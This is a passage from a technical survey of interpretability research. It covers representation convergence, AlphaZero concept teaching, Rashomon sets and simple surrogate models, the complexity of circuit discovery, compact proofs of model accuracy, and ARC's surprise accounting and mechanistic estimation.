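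To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour measure. However, the distances between neighbours did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other.

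*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is still no agreed account of what the representations would be converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar patterns of activation may reflect accidental correlations rather than the same content.

The size and brightness example shows how loosely these scores are connected to concepts. A network that uses s + b and s − b has the same nearest neighbours as one that uses s and b, so a perfect score would not show which variables its units compute. But in a network that uses 5s and b, object A's nearest neighbour changes from B to C, even though size and brightness are just as easy to read from it. Convergence between networks also doesn't show that people share the representation. The colour study is more relevant because it includes a comparison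 with human perception.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge the hope that better performance brings better-organised representations. They studied small networks that each draw one picture. The input is a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and the output is the pixel's colour. Because the inputs cover a flat grid, one can display each unit's activity as an image and see how the network builds its picture.

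One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. One line of descent led to a skull, though nobody had set a target. Kumar and colleagues then trained a randomly initialised network of equivalent architecture to copy the skull by gradient descent, which it did almost perfectly.

In the bred network, left–right symmetry appeared early and persisted from layer to layer, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network contained a patchwork of irregular patterns with no symmetry until the final output, and changing its weights only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure a fractured entangled representation, fractured because separate parts duplicate work that one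 part could do, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network had only mixed orderly variables together, as the units that compute s + b and s − b do. They looked at other combinations of the units and changed the weights in random directions. The disorder remained, while the bred network still varied in sensible ways.

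The experiment shows that a network can match a simple, regular function on every input without an equally orderly mechanism. It is less clear how much this implies about large models. The trained network had to reproduce only one picture and was trained on all of it, so it never had to generalise to new inputs. Having to generalise might have rewarded the use of symmetry. The comparison also favours the bred network, because people chose its ancestors by eye over many generations, and a network is more likely to survive such selection if small changes to it produce recognisable pictures.

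Kumar and colleagues mention that the language model GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as proof that it used different procedures for different objects, though one unreliable procedure could produce the same errors. They say such mistakes become rarer in larger models, but argue that the split between procedures could remain after the mistakes disappear.

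### Chess concepts that people did not have

AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing human games, is a good test of whether a network develops human concepts on its own. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that simple models could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may also use concepts that people lack.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such concepts and teach them to people. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v among the activations. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, which gives pairs of a preferred line of play and a worse one. The researchers looked for directions with few nonzero entries that satisfied

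v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the better and worse lines. A direction that meets these constraints may represent something that the better plan increases. They reversed the inequality to find things that a good plan avoids.

They concentrated on two late layers in which positions from AlphaZero's games varied along more dimensions than positions from grandmasters' games. They discarded directions that seemed to add nothing to what human games contain, as well as directions that were not teachable. To test teachability, they showed examples to another AI system and measured whether it improved on similar positions.

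For each remaining concept, Schut and colleagues collected positions whose solutions depended on it. In one, most players would continue an attack on the enemy king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps the advantage. Schut and colleagues found such concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them, so they taught them by example.

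Schut and colleagues taught the concept to four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. They measured how well the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves in positions that required the concept, before and after studying its solutions to similar positions. They report that the grandmasters improved and that their comments showed they understood the plans.

The study shows that such teaching is possible, but four participants are too few to measure how well it works. Scores could also have improved partly because participants got used to the format, or learned the general lesson that AlphaZero's best move is often counterintuitive. Because the researchers had kept only teachable concepts, the result cannot be used to estimate what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

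The study still makes it hard to limit "human-meaningful" to concepts that people already have. Under that definition, a description of AlphaZero's plan would have become meaningful only after the lesson, although the network had not changed. Engineers also had to learn the fast Fourier transform. Many of the chess concepts were new combinations of familiar ideas, used in situations where human principles would recommend something else, so there is no sharp line between old and new concepts.

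As with any useful description, a concept should count as learnable only if people can learn it in a reasonable time, apply it to new cases and answer what-if questions about it. If being able to memorise it were enough, a long list of exceptions would count. The grandmasters' improvement is some evidence that they could apply the concepts to new positions. Their comments are weaker evidence that they could answer what-if questions. Alison Hills also requires people to be able to put an explanation in their own words, which is harder for a concept that even its discoverers struggled to name.

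It also matters who has to learn the concepts. Schut and colleagues chose elite players because the new concepts might be just within their reach. A description that only a few world-class experts can follow might advance chess theory, but would be of little use to an ordinary engineer who has to check what a network will do.

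## When a small readable model can replace the network

An engineer who has to check what a network will do could also ignore its internal variables and use a surrogate model small enough to read. A surrogate only has to match outputs, so the question is how closely a given kind of readable model can approximate the network, and how large it must be to do so. Matching the network's accuracy is often easy, but reproducing its individual answers, including its mistakes, can be much harder.

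### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two camps. One assumes a simple equation for how nature produces the data and draws conclusions from its coefficients. The other treats nature as a black box and judges a model by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman preferred the second approach, but he thought the most accurate models were generally not the simple ones, a problem he called the Occam dilemma.

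His main example was decision trees. A tree asks a series of questions about the input, such as whether a patient is over 50, and each answer determines the next question until the tree reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. Breiman once showed a tree about court delays to a group of Colorado judges, and one of them recognised the slow district it had picked out. A random forest grows perhaps 100 trees, with some randomness in each, and lets them vote. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F and an A+. His error rates on new cases include these:

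| Task | Random forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Types of glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 3.4% | 12.4% |

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that for a large class of problems there is no dilemma between accuracy and simplicity. Breiman's single trees came from CART, a 1984 method that chooses each question by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and counts generalised additive models as simple too. These add up a separate curve for each variable, so the predicted risk of reoffending, for example, can fall with age and then level off.

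When Breiman's paper appeared, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, commented that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics had done equally well on test data. Making the models more complex did not improve on his main scorecard, which also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had earlier trained on the same data. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. When Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires in New York, complex methods also did no better than logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability.

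Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems, in which the same input can lead to different outcomes. For example, one of two people with identical credit records may repay a loan while the other defaults. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate vision and language, but classes both as noise-free, since whether a given photograph contains a chair, for example, does not vary. Breiman's figures fit this distinction fairly well. The single tree is only about one percentage point worse than the forest for diabetes but nine points worse for letters. The glass data fit less well, because the error rates are high and the gap is also large. With only 214 examples and six classes, though, the errors may have more to do with a shortage of data than with noise.

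### Why noise leaves room for simple models

Breiman also named the Rashomon effect, where many different models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A linear equation can use any of about 140,000 sets of five variables chosen from 30. Many of the resulting equations typically fit within 1% of the best one, and each leads to a different conclusion about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

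Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this into a definition. The Rashomon set contains every model f, from some chosen class, for which

L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ,

where L is the loss on the training data and θ is a small margin, such as 0.01. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

When the ratio is large, a simple model is more likely to be among the good ones. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models and 1% of them are nearly as accurate as the best. If someone picks 526 models at random to form a smaller class, Semenova and colleagues can guarantee with 99% probability that it will do almost as well as the full class. If only 0.1% were good, the smaller class would need 5,156 models. As Semenova and colleagues acknowledge, real classes of simple models are not random samples. But simple functions are often spread through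 a complicated class in a similar way, so that every complicated function has a simple one close to it.

Noise makes the Rashomon set larger. Suppose that each yes-or-no outcome differs from the best possible prediction with probability ρ. A model that departs from the best prediction in a share e of cases is then wrong with probability

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

Without noise, a model with e = 4% is four percentage points worse than the best. If the noise rate ρ is 0.25, the model's error rate is 27% and the best model's is 25%, a gap of two points. If ρ is 0.4, the gap is 0.8 points, so the model falls within a Rashomon set with a margin of one point.

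Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe another route to simpler models, through the analyst's choices. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, so complicated models overfit. The analyst sees the overfitting on held-out data and switches to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models is good. They also flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and counted every small tree in the Rashomon set, and on average the number rose with the noise. They prove parts of the argument but say that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

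But noise can't be the whole explanation. The next word of a text is far from certain even given all the words before it, so language modelling is noisy by Rudin's definition, yet no model small enough to fit on an index card predicts text as well as a language model. The likely reason is the amount of data. The sampling variation that favours simple models shrinks as examples accumulate, and with a trillion tokens even a tiny improvement in prediction is measurable. Each of Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons improves the predictions very slightly, but there are a great many such facts.

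### Matching the network instead of the data

A scorecard can predict defaults as well as a network does without describing the network. If each is wrong about 25% of the time, they could disagree about as many as half the applicants. This doesn't matter to a bank that can use the scorecard instead. But anyone who needs to know what the network will do must fit the scorecard to the network's outputs, which contain no noise because the learned function is fixed. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions labels that a complicated function generates without noise as a contrary case to the noise argument, and a network's outputs are such labels.

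Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study how well decision trees can match a fixed yes-or-no function. One first chooses a set of simple tests that the trees may use. A tree's error is the share of inputs on which it differs from the function, which depends on how common each input is. Its depth is the largest number of tests it applies to any input. They prove that exactly one of the following is true for any function and any suitably simple set of tests:

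- For some distribution of inputs, trees cannot get below a certain error, however deep they are.
- Trees can reach any accuracy on any distribution, but no formula gives a sufficient depth from the accuracy alone.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

"Suitably simple" means that the tests have a finite VC dimension, so they can't split arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way.

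A disk of radius 1 illustrates all of these outcomes. Suppose the function is 1 inside the disk and 0 outside. If the tests use only a point's horizontal position, no tree can distinguish a point in the disk from a point outside it directly above, so high accuracy is impossible. If the tests can check which side of any straight line a point is on, a tree can follow the circle as closely as required, but it needs more lines as the inputs concentrate near the edge. If no inputs fall between radius 1 and radius 1.1, a regular octagon fits in the gap, and eight tests are always enough.

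There are no intermediate cases, such as a depth that grows slowly as the required accuracy rises. The proof starts from a very weak requirement, say, that a tree should be right at least 60% of the time, though any figure above half would do.

Suppose that some depth d is enough to meet this requirement on every distribution. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that there is a weighted mixture of depth-d trees in which, for every single input, trees with at least 60% of the weight are right. If someone draws enough trees from the mixture, their majority vote is right on every input. Because the tests are simple, the number of trees needed, r, does not grow with the number of inputs. The r trees can then run one after another as a single tree of depth at most r × d, whatever the distribution. (If there are infinitely many inputs, the argument uses a finite sample large enough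 to represent them to the required accuracy, and the depth stays the same.)

Now suppose that no fixed depth is enough. For every depth, there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth are wrong more than 40% of the time. Given any proposed formula for the depth needed to reach a given error, we can mix these distributions, with a weight of 1/2 on a hard one, 1/4 on a harder one, 1/8 on one harder still, and so on. A tree that is wrong on at least 40% of the component with weight 1/1,024 has an overall error of at least 0.4/1,024. Any tree with a smaller overall error must therefore be wrong on less than 40% of that component, and we can choose the component so that this requires more depth than the formula allows. If we choose every component this way, the formula fails at arbitrarily small errors.

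The theorem shows that suitable trees exist, but Bressan and colleagues leave open how to find them. The fixed depth may also be too large to be useful. Every function of 20 yes-or-no inputs belongs to the fixed-depth case, because a tree can test all 20, but such a tree may need over a million leaves. Since every input to a digital computer is a finite string of bits, the size of the tree usually matters more in practice than which case applies.

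### Counting, parity and secret keys

Most functions have no small surrogate in any language. By the counting argument that Seiller used, nearly all functions of n bits need a description of about 2ⁿ bits. Allowing errors shortens the description, but it remains long. For 20 inputs, the full table has 1,048,576 bits. Most functions still need about 557,000 bits if the description may be wrong on 10% of inputs, and about 198,000 if it may be wrong on 25%. Like Seiller's result, these figures apply to functions picked at random, not to trained networks.

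A function can have a very short description in one language and an enormous one in another. The parity of k bits, for example, is 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. A tree that tests one bit at a time needs 2ᵏ leaves to compute it, or 1,048,576 for 20 bits, because changing any bit changes the answer, so the tree must read every bit. If all inputs are equally common, a tree that reads only 19 of the 20 bits is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. If a single test can check the parity of a group of bits, however, two leaves are enough. An engineer who can't find a small tree for a network can therefore conclude only that the function isn't simple in terms of the chosen tests.

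The choice between two general-purpose programming languages matters much less. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) restates a classic theorem that the lengths of a function's shortest programs in two such languages differ by at most a constant, because adding a translator lets a program written in one language run in the other. Decision trees have no such guarantee, since they can't count or repeat a step.

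A short description can also exist but be impossible to find in practice, as with the seed that produced a pseudorandom number generator's digits. Similarly, a pseudorandom function uses a secret key of, say, 128 bits to determine a whole table of inputs and outputs. Trying every key at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years, and a surrogate fitted to the outputs would do no better than guessing on new inputs. Cryptographers rely on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

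Pseudorandom functions are less of an obstacle to describing trained networks than they may seem. Training is also a feasible procedure that works from examples, so a network trained on a pseudorandom function's outputs would fail on new inputs too. If a network generalises, a feasible search has already found whatever it uses to do so. But that search produced millions of weights, and extracting a short program from them may still be hard, although someone with access to the weights has more to work with than the outputs alone.

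### Unavoidable errors and hard searches

Rao proves that if the shortest program for an explanation is significantly shorter than the shortest program for the network's function, the explanation and the network must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the network's function, and would be shorter than the shortest program that does so, which is impossible. Rao also argues that no regulatory system can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, negligible error and explanations people can understand.

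The theorem alone gives this conclusion little support. One mistake among 10²³⁶ possible images could well be negligible, and the theorem sets no minimum on how often mistakes occur in use. It also compares the explanation's length with that of the shortest program for the function, not with that of the weights, so an exact explanation can be far shorter than the weights if they are redundant, as compression results for language models suggest.

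Finding a good explanation inside the network is a separate difficulty. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study sufficient circuits, sets of neurons that still give the network's answer when everything else is removed. They prove that deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. A fast method that always worked would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. If the circuit must work for all inputs, the problem falls in a class that computer scientists believe is even harder.

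Checking every subset of neurons is infeasible, since even 1,000 neurons have about 10³⁰¹ subsets. The problem is still hard for shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of fast approximation, such as methods that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Even counting the sufficient circuits is hard, and the tiny XOR network had 85 of them. These results are for ordinary layered networks, but transformers contain such networks as components.

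A less ambitious search, for a quasi-minimal circuit, is easy. Such a circuit gives the network's answer and contains at least one neuron whose removal from the circuit is known to change that answer. A program can find one by deleting neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then putting the last one back. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues point out that one existing automated method works in much this way, removing each component whose deletion has little effect on behaviour. They think this explains why the method sometimes gives interesting results, and why its circuits often contain superfluous parts or fail on inputs not used in the search.

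### When a few interactions are enough

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has looked for conditions under which a short description must exist. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, hide parts of an input and measure how the output changes. Let u(T) be the network's score when only the words in the set T are visible, minus its score when every word is hidden. The interaction of a set of words S is

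I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) u(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of words in S. It measures the effect that appears only when all the words in S are visible together.

Suppose a network that rates film reviews raises its score by 2 for "good" alone, and lowers it by 0.5 for "not" alone and by 1.5 for "not good". The interaction between the two words is −1.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −3. Adding the interaction to the separate effects gives 2 − 0.5 − 3 = −1.5, the effect of "not good".

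Sums like this reproduce the output exactly for every way of hiding words. By itself, this is only another way of writing the table, because ten words have 1,024 subsets and therefore 1,024 interactions. The description is short only if most interactions are close to zero. Ren and colleagues prove a limit on the number of sizeable interactions under these conditions:

- No interaction involves more than M words.
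- On average, the network becomes more confident as more of the input is visible.
- Its confidence does not collapse when part of the input is hidden. With m′ words visible, the average score must be at least (m′/m)ᵖ times the average with m words visible, for some constant p.

For sets of a given size, the limit then grows roughly as nᵖ, where n is the number of words, but it becomes much weaker if positive and negative interactions nearly cancel. Measured values of p were mostly between 0.9 and 1.5.

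Ren and colleagues tested three language models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, on ten chosen words from each of 1,000 sentences. Confidence rose as required in 85% to 90% of the sentences. Those sentences had an average of 29 to 51 interactions, depending on the model, that were more than 5% as strong as the strongest one. The remaining sentences had 43 to 80. The theoretical limit averaged between 184 and 293, so the outputs were considerably simpler than the theorem requires.

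Ren and colleagues recognise that the conditions exclude parity. If ten bits are all ones and hiding a bit sets it to zero, each newly visible bit reverses the answer, so confidence does not rise steadily. By the same 5% rule, 386 of the interactions are sizeable, although one English sentence can describe the function. Like decision trees, lists of interactions cannot describe some simple functions briefly.

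For the sentences that meet the conditions, the result is encouraging but limited. Each sentence gets its own list of interactions, and a list of 50 may not be easy to read. Ren and colleagues cite evidence that inputs from the same category share many interactions, but this does not provide a single description of the whole network. Ten words are also very few, and measuring every interaction among 100 words would take about 10³⁰ runs of the network. The models date from 2022 and 2023 and are small by current standards.

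### Worst cases and trained networks

A proof of worst-case hardness means that no fast method works on every network, assuming the usual conjectures about computation, but the networks people actually train may not be hard. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small circuit for one input can be translated into the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. This problem is also NP-complete, but existing programs often solve large practical cases of it. Finding a circuit that works on all inputs can't be efficiently translated this way unless widely held conjectures are wrong.

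Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the experimental evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often give conflicting results or return circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. These poor results could mean either that the circuits are hard to find or that the methods are poor. People found a compact mechanism by hand in the network that adds modulo 113, but that network is tiny, and its task has an unusually neat mathematical structure.

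The positive results depend on properties that researchers can check in a particular network. They can measure whether its inputs stay away from the boundary between two answers, as in the example of the disk with a gap, or whether its confidence rises steadily as more of the input becomes visible. Without such a property, a surrogate may still work, but the only evidence is how often it agrees with the network on inputs not used to build it.

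## Scoring explanations by proofs and by estimates of average behaviour

Some researchers test a description of a network by using it to deduce a property of the network, such as its accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than by checking how often the two agree on test inputs. They then measure how close the deduced figure is to the true one and how much calculation it took. A better explanation should give a more accurate figure with less calculation, and researchers don't have to judge whether it sounds convincing.

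### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried scoring explanations by proofs on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the networks get 99.92% of them right on average.

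Each network has one attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it and copies whatever it attends to. For the input 50, 20, 7, 31, nearly all the attention goes to 50, so the network outputs 50.

A proof here is a calculation on the weights, plus a mathematical argument that its result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. Nearly all of a proof's length comes from the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure length in arithmetic operations. The longest proof runs the network on every input. A shorter one relies on a theorem that if a network of this type is right about certain sequences with at most three different numbers, such as 50, 20, 20, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31, it must also be right about 50, 20, 7, 31. A third proof uses the explanation itself. Because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, the proof can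 group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the whole group.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks. Checking the simpler sequences takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the guarantee falls by less than five percentage points.

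The last two rows differ only in how they handle a sum of two quantities. Suppose the first quantity is 5 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, while the second is 0 when y = 1 and 5 when y = 2. Their sum is always 5. A proof that saves time by minimising each quantity separately gives a bound of 0, because it uses a different y for each. A proof that uses the fact that the second quantity depends mainly on y can add that quantity's average for each y to the first before minimising, which recovers the 5. In the table, this change doubles the guarantee with almost no extra computation.

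Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. They counted how many numbers each proof leaves to be filled in by measurement, and found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer. The count was about a billion for running every input and 16,000 for the simpler sequences. I think a comparison between networks, which keeps the length of the proof fixed, is more convincing. Some of the shorter proofs assume that attention follows a single pattern, and they gave tighter guarantees for networks where this assumption was closer to true. The relationship was only moderate, with an R² of 0.41 in the clearest case.

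Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the method can grade any mechanistic explanation, however it was found. A tighter guarantee indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. The limit that Yip and colleagues proved for their modular-addition formula is a similar result. But Gross and colleagues learned nothing fundamentally new about their networks, which have only one layer, from the max-of-four proofs.

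### Why small errors ruin a proof

A guarantee has to hold whatever the unexplained parts of the network do, so a proof must assume they take their most harmful values. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which raises or lowers a score by 0.1. Together they shift the score by 10 if they all point the same way, but typically by only about 1 if their signs are random, because most of them cancel. If the right answer leads by 5, effects with random signs will almost never cause a mistake, but a proof can't guarantee the right answer unless it rules out the worst case.

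Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer network. The matrix that controls attention is a product of several others, and a single pattern approximates it well. But when they approximated each of those matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. In another proof, a crude limit on a part that hardly affects the output reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%. They suspect that why such errors don't build up often has no short explanation in human terms. Larger networks have many more layers in which worst-case errors can multiply.

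The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that helped to fund the work, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) points out that mathematicians face the same difficulty elsewhere. For example, they cannot prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but they expect it because they know of no reason for any digit to be favoured. ARC proposes to reason about networks in the same way, by assuming that their parts are unrelated except where someone has pointed out a connection, making a best guess on that basis, and revising it if another connection turns up.

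In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) applied the idea to a network that finds the largest of several numbers. His analysis roughly follows the proof that checks sequences with at most three different numbers, but it estimates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst. ARC reports that the results were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees were. However, an estimate can be wrong in either direction, for example if the small effects all pointed the same way and nobody had noticed.

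### Counting surprise

A best guess has no proof length, so it needs a different score. ARC's answer is surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both terms are measured in bits. The term for the explanation grows by one bit each time the explanation assumes something that had an even chance of being false. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation.

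ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight true-or-false inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half. Each half contains seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each of the 256 TRUE outputs carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. A first explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to state. An OR gate gives TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

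The next clue is in the NOT gates. At each of the eight places where the inputs enter, exactly one half has a NOT. At the seven later places, the two halves match. This makes the halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of a TRUE slightly, to about 78%. Specifying the 15 comparisons takes 15 bits, almost exactly what they save, but they are still useful because the last clue builds on them. The last clue is that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half, so the OR of the two is always TRUE.

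| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

This looks like a two-part description length, and ARC itself compares it with the Bayesian information criterion, but it counts different things. The shortest description of the circuit's outputs is something like "always TRUE", which takes very few bits and gives no reason. In surprise accounting, that statement doesn't reduce the total, because someone who merely observed 256 TRUEs still has 256 coincidences to explain. Deduction adds nothing to the total, so an explanation can include many pages of algebra that would hold for any circuit and still have a low surprise.

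Surprise accounting can also be used to decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC compares the total with the number of bits of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better one. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying it in negated form, so it knew there was no other structure to find. For a trained network, the number of bits of optimisation is usually uncertain, though it can't exceed the number of bits in the weights.

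The same scoring rule gives an answer to Bushnaq and Segerie's dispute about memorised facts. ARC would accept a lookup table as an explanation of what a network has memorised if no other explanation has lower total surprise. If the network generalises, an explanation that uses the rule behind the facts will probably have lower total surprise than the table.

### As accurate as sampling

Since 2025 ARC has mostly used a more practical score. People usually estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs and taking the mean. An explanation should let someone deduce that average at least as accurately with the same amount of computing. ARC calls the deduced figure a mechanistic estimate.

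ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from the problem of estimating how often an AI system would produce a catastrophic output when such outputs are rare. Suppose a second program, a detector, flags an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each condition holds for one input in a million. The chance of a flag is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸, so someone who only watched for flags would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their chances separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

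The example works only if the three conditions are independent. If one input in a million satisfied all three together, the true chance would be a trillion times higher than the estimate. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for independence. A real network will also rarely divide into three clean conditions.

ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let M(c, x) be the network's output, where x is the random part of the input and c is a context that selects a question about the network. For each architecture, the principle says, there is an estimator G that works for every setting of the weights. For each setting there is also an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights. Given π, a context c and a tolerance ε, the estimator takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error satisfies

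average over c of (G − mean of M(c, x) over x)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(c, x) over x.

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. If the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25. With 10,000 runs, ε² is 0.0001 and the expected squared error is 0.000025, so the typical error is half a percentage point.

The context prevents π from just containing the answer, as it could if there were only one question. Because there are many possible questions and π's length is limited, π has to contain something that helps with all of them. The limit rests on the philosophical judgement that an object with far more structure than it has room to store would be an outrageous coincidence.

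G must also be mechanistic, a term for which ARC has no formal definition. Roughly, the estimate has to follow from the network's structure and not from a generalisation over examples. For example, suppose π suggests an average of 0, and G then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Generalising from those inputs would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural information suggesting that the other inputs behave the same way. As a rule of thumb for spotting estimators that aren't mechanistic, ARC suggests looking for random or pseudorandom sampling, but it says that this test isn't entirely correct.

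The missing definition matters a good deal because plain sampling already meets the conditions on time and error, so only the undefined word makes the principle new. ARC says its researchers have firm enough opinions about what counts to guide their work, which seems true of the particular algorithms they have published. But without a definition, nobody can yet prove or refute the principle as a whole.

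ARC believes the principle because it thinks a reliable difference from the default guess must have a cause. If the default guess is that a circuit gives 1 half the time, but it does so only 49% of the time, about 10,000 samples will reveal the difference. The cause may be that some gates share inputs, which π can identify. Or perhaps only the first ten input bits matter, and the circuit happens to give 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason in that case, but π can specify which bits matter and G can check the combinations. With time for only 512 of them, G would do slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle requires G only to match sampling. ARC hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, because they have more structure.

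### Wide networks with random weights

The principle has had its clearest success on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks made of ordinary layers. The weights are random, and the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output from its weights.

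The method tracks the distribution of values through the network rather than individual inputs. For example, a middle unit might have two independent, normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum is then also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. We can therefore calculate, without running the unit, that its mean output after it sets negative values to zero is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

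The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow a bell curve and may be correlated. Wu and colleagues describe these inputs by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from the bell curve in increasing detail. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a maximum order K. For wide networks, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units in a layer. Raising K therefore makes the estimate more accurate, but it also takes more computation.

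They prove that the basic version matches sampling, up to a constant factor, for networks of any fixed depth that are wide enough. A more efficient version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n when high accuracy is needed. The proofs assume that the nonlinear step is a polynomial, but the experiments used the usual one, which sets negative values to zero. With 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two middle layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight middle layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

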